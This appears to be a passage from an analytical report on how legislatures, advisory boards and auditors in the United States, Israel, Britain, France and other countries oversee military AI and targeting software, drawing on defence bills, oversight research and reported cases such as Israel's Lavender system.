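After President Trump lost the 2020 election, his administration removed several prominent members of the Defense Policy Board, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. It also put two of his former campaign officials on the Defense Business Board. In early 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed hundreds of members across the department's boards and suspended most of the boards' work for a review. By dismissing nearly everyone, Austin avoided choosing by party, but he also removed people whom nobody had accused of anything. The Defense Innovation Board did not get a new chair until 2022.

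In April 2025 the department under Hegseth again dismissed the members of its main boards, saying it needed "fresh thinking". In January 2026 he merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as a way to end overlapping groups and get answers faster. One board can be quicker than two, but a minister can no longer see whether two boards disagree.

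The merged board first met in May 2026, just over a year after the dismissals. By then Hegseth had already issued his AI strategy.

### The boards in December 2026

At least four Pentagon boards existed or had been announced by late 2026 that could influence decisions about military AI.

| Board | Who sits on it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | 33 members by June 2026, chaired by Milan Nikolich | Technology, manufacturing and how the department buys things |
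| Defense Policy Board | 15 members, chaired by Robert Lighthizer, a former trade negotiator | Strategy and policy |
| Homeland Defense Board | Hegseth is to be its chair | Military support for homeland security |
| Air Force Scientific Advisory Board | 14 members appointed in July 2026 | Science for the air and space forces |

The department also plans a committee on troops' health and performance, according to Kime (2026), in *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health*.

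As of early December, the new appointees do not seem to have issued any public advice on AI as a board. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board lists generative AI among recent topics, but that appears to refer to its predecessors' studies. Its first tasks were to review a missile test site in the Pacific and to improve how the department delivers software. The software task could affect AI, since faster delivery would also apply to retrained recognisers. The board's first meeting was closed to the public.

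Nikolich and another member work at the Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does much of its research for the Pentagon. The Defense Policy Board includes a retired admiral, several former officials and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in AI and military drone companies. Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026) reports ethics groups' warnings about new members' financial stakes in the defence industry. Such stakes are a reason to ask who else the secretary consulted, though they don't show that the members' advice is bad.

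*Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board* (Seck, 2026) describes a plan that goes further than any of these ties, because the secretary himself would chair the board. A secretary who chairs his own advisers may get useful help carrying out a policy, but they are unlikely to tell him that the policy is wrong.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the Science, Technology and Innovation Board into law, which would make it harder to abolish, but the bill stalled after a failed vote. Will Roper, who served on the Defense Innovation Board until 2025, told Aerospace America that such boards can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger". He thinks a board's usefulness depends on things Congress cannot legislate, such as how hard the members work and whether the department's leaders want their advice.

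## What can a legislature demand to know?

Even when the Pentagon's leaders don't want advice, Congress can question them in public, order them to report in writing, withhold money until they answer, or forbid them to field a weapon. These tools are listed from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones require their drafters to know more about the weapon.

### From a hearing to a ban

| Tool | With the recogniser | What secrecy does | What a shortage of technical staff does |
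|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A senator asks a general how often it mistakes tractors for tanks | The general answers behind closed doors, and the senator cannot repeat it | Nobody has prepared the next question when he says "95%" |
| Required report | The army must send its results in fog every year | The useful part goes into a classified annex that few aides can read | Nobody notices what the army left out |
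| Condition on money | The army gets the last quarter of the drone's budget after a test in fog | Legislators cannot defend the condition without revealing the weakness | The condition names a test that any drone would pass |
| Limit in law | No drone may attack without an operator's approval | Outsiders cannot see whether a secret programme obeys | The wording misses the next system or bans a harmless one |

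A hearing puts an official on record, but secrecy can protect a false answer. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but could not say so in public. Americans found out that June, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme. Clapper apologised for the answer and stayed in office until 2017. In Feaver's terms, Wyden was a principal who detected the problem at once but could neither prove it to voters nor punish it.

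Secrecy can keep written reports from the people who would understand them. Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their aides do. For the most sensitive programmes, the law lets the defence secretary limit disclosure to the senior members of each party on the defence committees. A legislator might then have the recogniser's test results but not be allowed to show them to the one aide who knows statistics.

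A legislature can get answers faster by withholding money. Congress's defence bill for fiscal 2026 would have withheld a substantial part of Hegseth's travel budget until legislators received unedited videos of American airstrikes in the Caribbean. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 17 December that he was due to give the armed services committees the video of one bombing that day. The condition required no technical knowledge, since everyone understands what an unedited video is. A committee could likewise withhold money until it received the unedited log of 1,000 alerts chosen by an auditor. If the condition were instead that the army "demonstrates adequate reliability", the army would decide what that meant.

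A legal limit is the strongest tool and the hardest to draft. In December 1985 Congress barred the air force from testing its anti-satellite missile against targets in space, and the programme ended within a few years. Other countries' radars could have detected a breach of that ban, but nobody watching the army's drone from outside could tell whether a software update had given it a mode that attacks without approval. Bans on suppliers are easier to check. The fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But such a ban does not show whether the permitted models work.

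### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972, when members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised the office. Its analysts usually spent a year or more on a study, with an advisory panel that included people who disagreed, as in the study of Reagan's missile shield. They set out options and left the recommendations to legislators. By 1995 the office had published about 750 reports, and its final yearly budget was about $22 million.

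Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress's own staff. Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment's studies arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform and overlapped with other agencies' work. Some conservatives also resented its reports on the missile shield. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, led an attempt to save the office, but it closed in September 1995. The political scientist Bruce Bimber has argued that the office became neutral because it served committees led by both parties. Its neutrality made its studies credible but may also have left it without a party to defend it.

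Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to do so, but the final bill negotiated with the Senate left the money out. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team that year, which now does much of the office's former work. The Congressional Research Service explains policy to members and answers their questions, and a fellowship called TechCongress temporarily places technologists in congressional offices.

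These replacements have expertise, but GAO has mostly audited how the department manages military AI, whereas the old office asked whether the missile shield's software could ever be trusted. GAO also depends on the legislators it serves for funding. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget roughly in half, although the final law kept it about level.

### What Congress ordered for 2026

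Congress has few experts of its own, so it mostly orders the department to examine itself and report back. It does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Three sections of the fiscal 2026 act matter most for civilian control of AI.

Section 1061 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver of Directive 3000.09's senior reviews. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though the department may add a classified annex. This builds on two earlier laws. Since fiscal 2024 the department has had to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should hear about a rewrite even if the public does not. Since fiscal 2025 it has also had to send them a yearly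 report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, a requirement that lasts until the end of 2029.

If the deputy secretary waived review of the army's drone, the committees would learn of it within a month. But the army could field many drones in that time, and the section does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated, so a six-month waiver could run for three years without Congress being notified again. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Congress could also publish the unclassified notices, since voters otherwise cannot tell whether there have been no waivers or many.

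Section 1533 requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum scores, which is sensible for technology that changes fast. It also did not define "ultimate use case-based risk", the basis for deciding how thoroughly to assess a model.

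The framework is due about a year and a half after the act became law. If the army retrains its recogniser every week, it will have gone through about 75 versions by then. The recogniser might not be assessed at all, because the duty to assess applies only to "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A targeting system with 300 operators falls below the threshold, which an office chatbot easily meets. The definition also excludes systems still in research or testing.

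Under section 1535, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead an AI Futures Steering Committee. It must prepare policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and assess what adversaries are likely to do with such systems. That assessment would give Congress something to compare with the services' claims about rivals. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. It may meet just three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates who cannot settle disputes between the services.

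| Order | Deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee (1535) | 1 April 2026 | No public sign of it by 30 June |
| Set up the assessment team (1533) | 1 June 2026 | The department owed the defence committees a briefing within 30 days of doing so |
| Steering committee's report (1535) | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment framework (1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
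| Assessments of major systems (1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Notice of a waiver (1061) | 30 days after each waiver | Goes to the committees, with no duty to publish |

The law doesn't require an announcement about the steering committee, so the lack of public news does not prove that the department missed the April deadline. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such a letter takes little effort and may matter more than the statute's wording, since officials attend first to what members of Congress keep asking about. It will matter especially after January, when the committee will have nothing further to deliver but will continue until the end of 2027.

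### The Senate and House drafts for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027, finished in June 2026, would go beyond requiring reports and write rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into law. It largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its text. It also draws on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep humans in authority over lethal force, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft still supports the use of these weapons, and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Arms Control Today.

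| Senate provision | What it would add for the recogniser | What a legislator would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision, with ways to intervene or end an attack | The operator must be able to watch the drone and stop it | How many seconds does the operator have? |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | An auditor could reconstruct why it chose a tractor | Who may read the records, and how long does the army keep them? |
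| Test criteria, including realistic trials against enemies who adapt | Testers would have to try netting and decoys | Does the Pentagon test office have the staff? |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A fault that one unit finds could reach the others | Who decides what counts as a near miss? |
| A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Nothing directly | What may AI do in warning and targeting? |

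The draft would also put the directive's review process into law. That would protect the reviews from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which cannot waive a law. The draft does not directly mention the waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear what would happen to it. The testing provision has a more practical weakness, because it gives the Pentagon test office a large new job in a year when the department asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

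The records and the repository would help civilians most, because they would produce evidence that the army now has little reason to collect. But an image-recognition model's "logic" is hard to record. Engineers can save the picture, the confidence score and the software version, but they may be unable to say why the model mistook a trailer for a tank. Someone else could still check the model's answer against the saved picture.

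The repository would depend on people's willingness to report, and operators who expect punishment will report only what they cannot hide. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA and usually escape a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Legislators would also have to read the totals carefully. If one brigade reports 40 near misses in 10,000 flights and another reports 2, the first may have worse drones or more honest operators. Planting false alerts that both brigades should report would help legislators tell which.

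The nuclear ban covers a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It doesn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to forbid in a separate bill. It also wouldn't stop a president from ordering a launch after AI wrongly reported incoming missiles. The president would have a few minutes to find the error, but a human would still have made the decision, as the ban requires.

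The House draft gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would order the department to update its policy within a year, with procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. In one respect it goes further than the existing directive, by extending the policy to software that supports or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about force. That includes software for planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them.

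This would cover the headquarters version of the army's recogniser, which lists vehicles for pilots to bomb and currently falls outside the directive. The phrase is broad enough to include a weather forecast if commanders use it to decide when to attack, so the department would need to set a sensible threshold. Bill Bender, a retired general and former air force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such software "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He thought the hard part would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. To address that problem, Basumallik and colleagues propose letting strict rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them.

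The two drafts would work better together. The Senate draft's records would show how a machine selected a target, and the House draft's wider scope would apply the policy to the software that now selects many targets.

### A defence bill tied to a war

Neither set of rules was law in early December 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The House Armed Services Committee's Republican and Democratic leaders, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, had released draft proposals on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). By July the war with Iran had divided the parties. Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill because of the war, and a week later the House narrowly passed its own, with most Democrats opposed. Smith argued that supporting anything in defence meant supporting the war "de facto", Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15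 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House leaders had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

A legislator who liked the AI provisions could not vote for them alone, because they were part of a larger bill that Congress passes every year. Such a bill carries provisions that would never get a vote of their own, but a dispute over something else in it can also delay them.

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards combining the NDAA with a stopgap budget and other bills. He told reporters that the NDAA "has come together" well enough to pass if attached to another bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Four days later, House leaders still preferred to pass the stopgap first and consider the NDAA the following week. Politico expected senators to release the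 text as early as that day (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms*).

No final text was public on 7 December, so nobody outside the negotiations could say which AI provisions had survived. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Thune described the bills in the package as ones that committees of both parties and both chambers had agreed on. That suggests the negotiators had settled most of the wording. When the text appears, readers can check first whether it still includes the duty to keep target-selection records, and then whether the rules cover planning software. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

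### Reports that took 200 hours and now take five

Many of the provisions in both acts require a report from the department. GAO counted about 1,400 reporting requirements for the department in 2020, up from about 500 in 2000. The Pentagon now drafts some of these reports with AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says one report that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Promoting AI is part of Michael's job, so his example is better evidence of what the department hopes to do than of how much time it typically saves.

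The favourable reading is that Congress will get its information sooner. Much of a mandated report is facts the department already has, such as how many drones it bought and what they cost. Officials gain little by spending weeks formatting these facts, and the information is less useful to legislators if it arrives after they vote. If the department saved 195 hours on each of the 1,400 reports, it would free about 273,000 hours, or the yearly work of some 130 people, a few of whom could test recognisers.

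The other reading is that Congress will receive reports nobody has thought through. Reporting requirements are useful partly because they make officials find things out. An officer who has to explain in writing how operators reject false alerts may call a unit and discover that they don't reject them. Some of the 200 hours probably went on calls like that, and on arguments between testers and lawyers over what the department could honestly say. AI can produce a fluent explanation without anyone calling the unit. If a report contains 60 factual claims, five hours allows five minutes to check each, even if writing takes no time, which is enough to check a date or a price but not an error rate.

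Which reading is right probably depends on the kind of report. AI is well suited to compiling an inventory. It is less suited to writing a waiver notice, because Congress asked for the reason behind a decision, and a model can easily supply a better reason than the one the deputy secretary had. It is also less suited to the steering committee's January report, whose value depends on senior officials having disagreed and reached a view.

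A committee can protect itself without banning AI. It can ask the department to attach the underlying data and name an official who will answer for each main finding, then call that official to a hearing. Someone who worked through the evidence will be able to explain why the fog results exclude November, even if AI wrote the text. Committee staff can also use AI, for example to compare this year's report with last year's and list every figure that has been dropped.

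### What legislators gain by asking

Legislators who have the power to demand information may still have little reason to use it. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz coined the terms "police patrol", for routine inspection, and "fire alarm", for responding to complaints, to explain why Congress seemed to neglect oversight. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because routine inspection takes time and mostly finds nothing voters care about, while answering a complaint earns credit. By that reasoning, a representative who spends a month examining the recogniser's false alarm rate gains little if the rate turns out to be acceptable.

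Jobs are a more direct interest. In 2012 the US Army wanted to pause upgrades to its Abrams tanks, but Congress kept paying for them, partly to preserve work at a plant in Lima, Ohio. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. In January 2025 Anduril, which makes them, announced plans for a factory in Ohio where it expected to employ more than 4,000 people. A representative from such a district may not welcome a test that stops production. But local interests don't always win. In 2009, after the president threatened a veto and the defense secretary opposed the purchase, the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more F-22 fighters, which had suppliers in more than 40 states. Software may be easier to reject than hardware, because the army can replace a bad model and keep the factory that builds the drone.

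Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied congressional investigations from 1898 to 2014 and found that the House investigates the president much more when the other party controls it. Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will take over its committees, which can issue subpoenas, in January. The department can therefore expect more questions about military AI. Some will be meant mainly to embarrass the president, but the alert logs would provide the same evidence whatever a chair's motive for obtaining them.

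Republicans have also pressed the department, despite party loyalty. They controlled both chambers when Congress passed the condition on Hegseth's travel money, and they led the committee that produced the Senate's AI rules. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. Legislators of any party dislike having information withheld from them, so they may be more willing to demand it than to restrict a weapon their president wants.

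Legislators' interest rises most after failures. Congress reorganised the military command in 1986 after a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 and a poorly coordinated invasion of Grenada in 1983. Military AI may get the same attention after a disaster, but by then the evidence may be gone, as it largely was for the Patriots that fought without data recorders. A committee could require the army now to keep the recogniser's logs for five years. Few voters would notice the requirement, but it would preserve evidence that the rest of Congress would want after an attack on the wrong vehicle.

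## How do other countries arrange these checks?

In many democracies other than the United States, members of the defence committee would not be allowed to read the recogniser's logs. The table compares five countries on who builds military AI, who tests it, who outside the armed forces sees the results, and who can stop it.

| Country | Who builds it | Who tests it | Who outside the forces sees results | Who can stop it |
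|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly companies | The services, with the Pentagon test office overseeing some programmes | The secretary, Congress and GAO | The secretary, the president or Congress |
| Israel | Military intelligence, for the best-known targeting software | The army, as far as the public knows | Some members of parliament, if the army tells them | Commanders and the government |
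| Britain | Companies and the ministry's own laboratory | Project teams, the laboratory and the services | Ministers, officials and the national auditor | Ministers |
| France | Companies and an agency inside the ministry | The ministry's procurement directorate and the services | Ministers and officials | The minister or the president |
| China | Military institutes, state-owned arms makers and private firms | Mostly military bodies | Party leaders | The party's Central Military Commission |

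Political leaders in all five countries can stop a system. The countries differ more in whether anyone independent sees results that would give those leaders a reason to stop it.

### What Israeli officers alleged

Israel's military intelligence branch built much of its own targeting software, so the army is unlikely to face a supplier in open court, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But the line between army and industry is blurred. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the intelligence unit 8200 quickly developed new AI with reservists at a centre called "the Studio", according to Al-Quds (2025), summarising another newspaper's report. Some of these reservists work for large technology companies in civilian life.

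*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) quotes six unnamed intelligence officers, who said this scoring software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army let officers adopt the software's lists without checking the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of the markings were errors, some of them people with no connection to militants. The army usually attacked the men at home at night, with their families present, and used another system, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when they had arrived.

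One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them.

The officers reportedly said that the army had approved this use of Lavender after analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand. This is a meaningful test, because if 90% of a sample of 300 were correctly identified, the true share would probably be between 87% and 93%. But it measures only how well Lavender's results match the army's own idea of a militant. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the story, repeated a claim that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the analysts also counted such workers as militants, they would have marked those errors as correct.

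The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also alleged 20-second reviews, and reported that Israel routinely ran its systems with confidence as low as 80% that a target was legitimate. That could be consistent with the 10% error rate. If the scores are accurate, one in five people scoring 80% would be misidentified, but the error rate for the whole list would be lower because most people on it would score higher. Lowering the threshold produces more targets and more mistakes, and it is not publicly known whether an Israeli minister approved that tradeoff.

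### What the army replied

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack.

A longer account by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure. Habsora, the Hebrew name for Gospel, suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to examine. The analyst must check each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians from that attack. Neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the only basis for choosing a target.

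Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. An analyst who glances at a file for 20 seconds may count under the rules as having "independently examined" it. Records of how long each review took, and how often analysts rejected a suggestion, would settle much of the dispute. The army and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender tries to predict who is a militant, and only someone with access to the software could tell who is right.

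Outsiders do not have that access. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it was not possible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it relied on them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the army opened its systems.

### Who has examined the software since

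In December 2023 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom of information request about Gospel and urged the army's chief lawyer to examine it. According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army answered in February 2024 that the software shows analysts the information behind each recommendation, and that at least one other person reviews every decision. The army's lawyers added that its use was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law, stating this as a conclusion, much as Hegseth did in his letters to Congress about Anthropic. In April ACRI and another group asked the attorney general for an independent outside investigation.

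The Jerusalem Post had described the original request as a typical first step towards a petition to Israel's High Court. No public ruling on the targeting software seems to have followed.

The Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has wide access to secrets. Ofer Shelah, a member from 2013 to 2019, writes in INSS's *Parliamentary Oversight of the Security Establishment and Security Policy* that members of several subcommittees see more than most cabinet ministers do. The members undergo no security checks, and he recalls very few leaks from the subcommittees. But they may not bring advisers into the room, so a member who saw Lavender's error rate could not have an aide who understands statistics there to help.

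The committee also has little power to make officials appear. The law sets no penalty for those who refuse, and ministers sometimes forbid their subordinates to attend. In 2013 Avigdor Liberman, then the committee's chairman, sponsored a bill to fine people who stayed away or withheld documents, but he opposed it after he became foreign minister. During the 1973 war, the prime minister appeared before the full committee three times in 19 days. During the 51-day Gaza operation of 2014, the prime minister appeared once. He was angry when members leaked his answers, and Shelah thinks he had reason to be. The army's chief of staff first appeared before the committee in May 2026, about 14 months after taking office, according to Haredim 10's *The Chief of Staff participated for the first time* (2026).

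The committee seldom publishes its minutes, so it may have questioned officers about Lavender in secret. In January 2025 the Knesset's subcommittee on AI openly debated a different worry, whether Israel was falling behind other countries, according to the minutes of the session, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025).

Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government, complained in *The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber* (2024) that the country had no long-term national AI strategy. A 2026 audit warned that the government risked falling behind in its own use of AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. The comptroller has had more trouble auditing military subjects. His report on the war left out military issues because he and the army were in dispute over them, according to Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for war failings on civilian matters*.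 The Jerusalem Post reported that the army wanted to postpone his investigation of the security failures of 7 October until after the war, and that the High Court froze it.

His defence auditors do know what they would look for. *איומי סייבר על מערכות ביטחוניות בלתי מאוישות בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* (Dahan, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), an article on cyber threats to uncrewed systems, proposes that the armed forces record every version of a model, the data it learned from and who is responsible for it. Engineers would repeat a fixed set of tests before using a new version, and an auditor could reproduce a small sample of its decisions. The army would have to report how many errors the model makes and of what kinds. A minister could find answers to most questions about the recogniser in these records. Three of the four authors are reserve officers, so civilian auditors may also have learned their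 trade in the forces.

The best-known outside intervention so far has come from a company. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. That dispute concerned surveillance, and Microsoft had no similar control over software that the army ran on its own machines.

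### Britain

Britain, France and China have joined the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, but Israel has not. Britain publishes its rules for military AI but rarely the results of its reviews or tests.

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted the government to define autonomous weapons and keep AI out of nuclear command. It also warned that Parliament could not oversee autonomous weapons without timely information. The government declined to adopt a definition.

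Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its rules for "dependable" AI, called JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to office software, so they would cover a headquarters program that lists targets for pilots, which the US Directive 3000.09 does not. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep reviewing a system while it is in service, and each main part of the ministry must name a senior person responsible for AI. These requirements are sensible, but the ministry can change them without asking Parliament, and its own staff judge whether a project has met them.

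The ministry also consults an AI ethics panel that includes outside academics and people from industry. The panel gives advice but cannot block a project. In 2023 the Lords committee asked the ministry to publish the panel's minutes and to let the panel examine how ethical principles work in armed conflict. A panel that discusses only general policy would probably never learn that a particular recogniser identifies tractors as targets.

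The House of Commons Defence Committee also reported on AI in January 2025. It found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions and its achievements, and pressed the ministry to improve its skills, data and computing. Like the Knesset, the committee was asking whether the country had enough military AI. Legislators can judge that from budgets and staff numbers, but they would need test results to judge whether the AI works. Britain's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, has a legal right to see the ministry's documents, so it could examine the recogniser's results much as GAO could. But Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon test office, which is legally required to report to the legislature.

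### France

In 2024 France's armed forces ministry tried to solve the problem of expertise by founding AMIAD, an agency that employs engineers to develop AI for the forces and answers to the minister. A minister who doubts the army's 95% figure can ask engineers who do not work for the army. This is close to what Johansen and Kruck call centralised capacity-building, and it has the weakness they describe, which is that the state must keep up with companies. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French AI company, under the agency's supervision.

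An agency that builds a recogniser also has a reason to judge it favourably. France's procurement directorate is separate from the army and tests weapons before the forces accept them, but it also buys them. Neither body is independent in the way an outside auditor is.

The dependence on officers may still be weaker than in some countries. *How Do We Watch the Watchers?* (Alves Pimenta, 2023) compares the defence ministries of Brazil, France and the United States. It extends agency theory by treating a ministry's civilian staff as a second agent, with its own knowledge and interests. In Brazil, officers dominate the ministry, so the minister hears mostly from them. In France, civil servants hold important posts and work independently of the officers, so the minister can compare two accounts. The study is about ministries in general. A second account of a recogniser would help only if the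 civil servants had data from outside the army.

France's defence ethics committee, created in 2020, includes civilians and officers chosen by the minister. In 2021 it advised the government to renounce lethal weapons that act entirely outside human command, and to accept partly autonomous ones under conditions. The committee published this opinion, so legislators can quote it to a minister who departs from it. The opinion sets out principles, but there is little public evidence about whether particular French systems meet them.

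### Parliaments without the evidence

Legislators in many other democracies are in a similar position to those in Britain and France. *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald, 2023) compared fifteen democracies and found that only Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had as much information, interest and influence as the US Congress. Elsewhere, many members of defence committees have no access to classified material, and most committees have very small staffs. Legislators in Chile were still trying to find out how much the country spent on its armed forces. Most of the officers the researchers asked said they thought about the legislature little or not at all when making decisions.

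In terms of the earlier calculation, those officers put the chance that legislators would detect shirking close to zero. A drone that both the minister and the army want would then face no outside check. That matters because, as *Overseen or Overlooked?* (Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman, 2025) points out, ministers may also be tempted to hide problems.

Oversight varied widely among presidential systems and among parliamentary ones, although the researchers had expected the two types to differ. It depended more on which committees had the job and how firmly the government controlled them. Party discipline usually stifles oversight in Canada and New Zealand. Britain does better because members of the governing party are more willing to defy it, and Australia does better because the government often lacks a majority in the upper house. In coalitions, each party wants some scrutiny of ministries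 run by its partners, but not enough to bring down the government.

Germany's legislature, the Bundestag, has strong powers over defence. Its budget committee has traditionally had to approve every defence contract above €25 million. An order for 500 armed drones at €50,000 each would reach that limit, so legislators could demand the fog results before the army signed. The Bundestag also has a commissioner for the armed forces, who reports to its defence committee.

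Saideman and colleagues recommend that other parliaments set up a committee devoted to defence and let its members see classified information. The Knesset's experience suggests that parliaments should also require officials to appear before the committee and give at least one technical adviser security clearance.

### Oversight by trust

Some parliaments get information by cooperating with the armed forces. Lagassé and Saideman (2018), in *When civilian control is civil*, call this "community policing" and found it in Belgium and New Zealand. Parliament tries to build confidence with those it oversees. Officials are open with legislators, who in return respect the ministry's freedom to make decisions. The table follows the researchers' comparison of this method with the two older ones.

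| | Police patrol | Fire alarm | Community policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust between the two sides | Low | Moderate | High |
| Effort for legislators | High | Low | Low |
| Information they get | Much | Little | Much |
| How they influence the forces | Penalties and rewards | Penalties | Rewards |

Belgium conducts these checks in secret. In October 2016 Russia accused the Belgian air force of killing civilians in Syria. A security-cleared committee met and saw enough information to satisfy the opposition that the charge was false, according to Lagassé and Saideman in *When Civilian Oversight is 'Civil'*. New Zealand's committee instead questions officials in public, using unclassified material. Both arrangements grew out of failures. Belgium created a special committee on defence purchases after several senior officials resigned over alleged bribes from the aircraft makers Agusta and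 Dassault, according to *Strengthening parliamentary oversight of defence procurement* (2021).

Lagassé and Saideman call the method "inherently fragile", and New Zealand soon provided an example. In 2017 two journalists alleged that a 2010 raid by its special forces in Afghanistan had killed civilians, which the defence force had repeatedly denied. A government inquiry reported in 2020 that a child had probably died and that the military had given ministers and the public incorrect information for years, though the inquiry found no organised cover-up. Legislators had trusted the forces, but the case showed them that they also needed routine monitoring, and in 2023 Parliament created an independent inspector-general of defence.

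The researchers' later comparison is also less favourable to New Zealand. Its committee may learn a good deal about budgets and purchases, but members did not see classified material in 2016, when the researchers interviewed them. The chief of the defence force said then that he would have liked them to have access so that he could brief them better.

For the recogniser, trust would make officers more willing to tell a committee about the faults they know of. But a committee that relies on the officers' goodwill may hesitate to ask for an independent test, which would reveal faults the officers don't know about. The evidence for the model comes mostly from interviews in two small countries, and none of it concerns AI.

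### China

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party. The party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands them, and no court or legislature can overrule it. But Xi has the same information problem as an elected minister. The people who could tell him whether a recogniser works are mostly officers and arms makers, who may gain if he believes it does.

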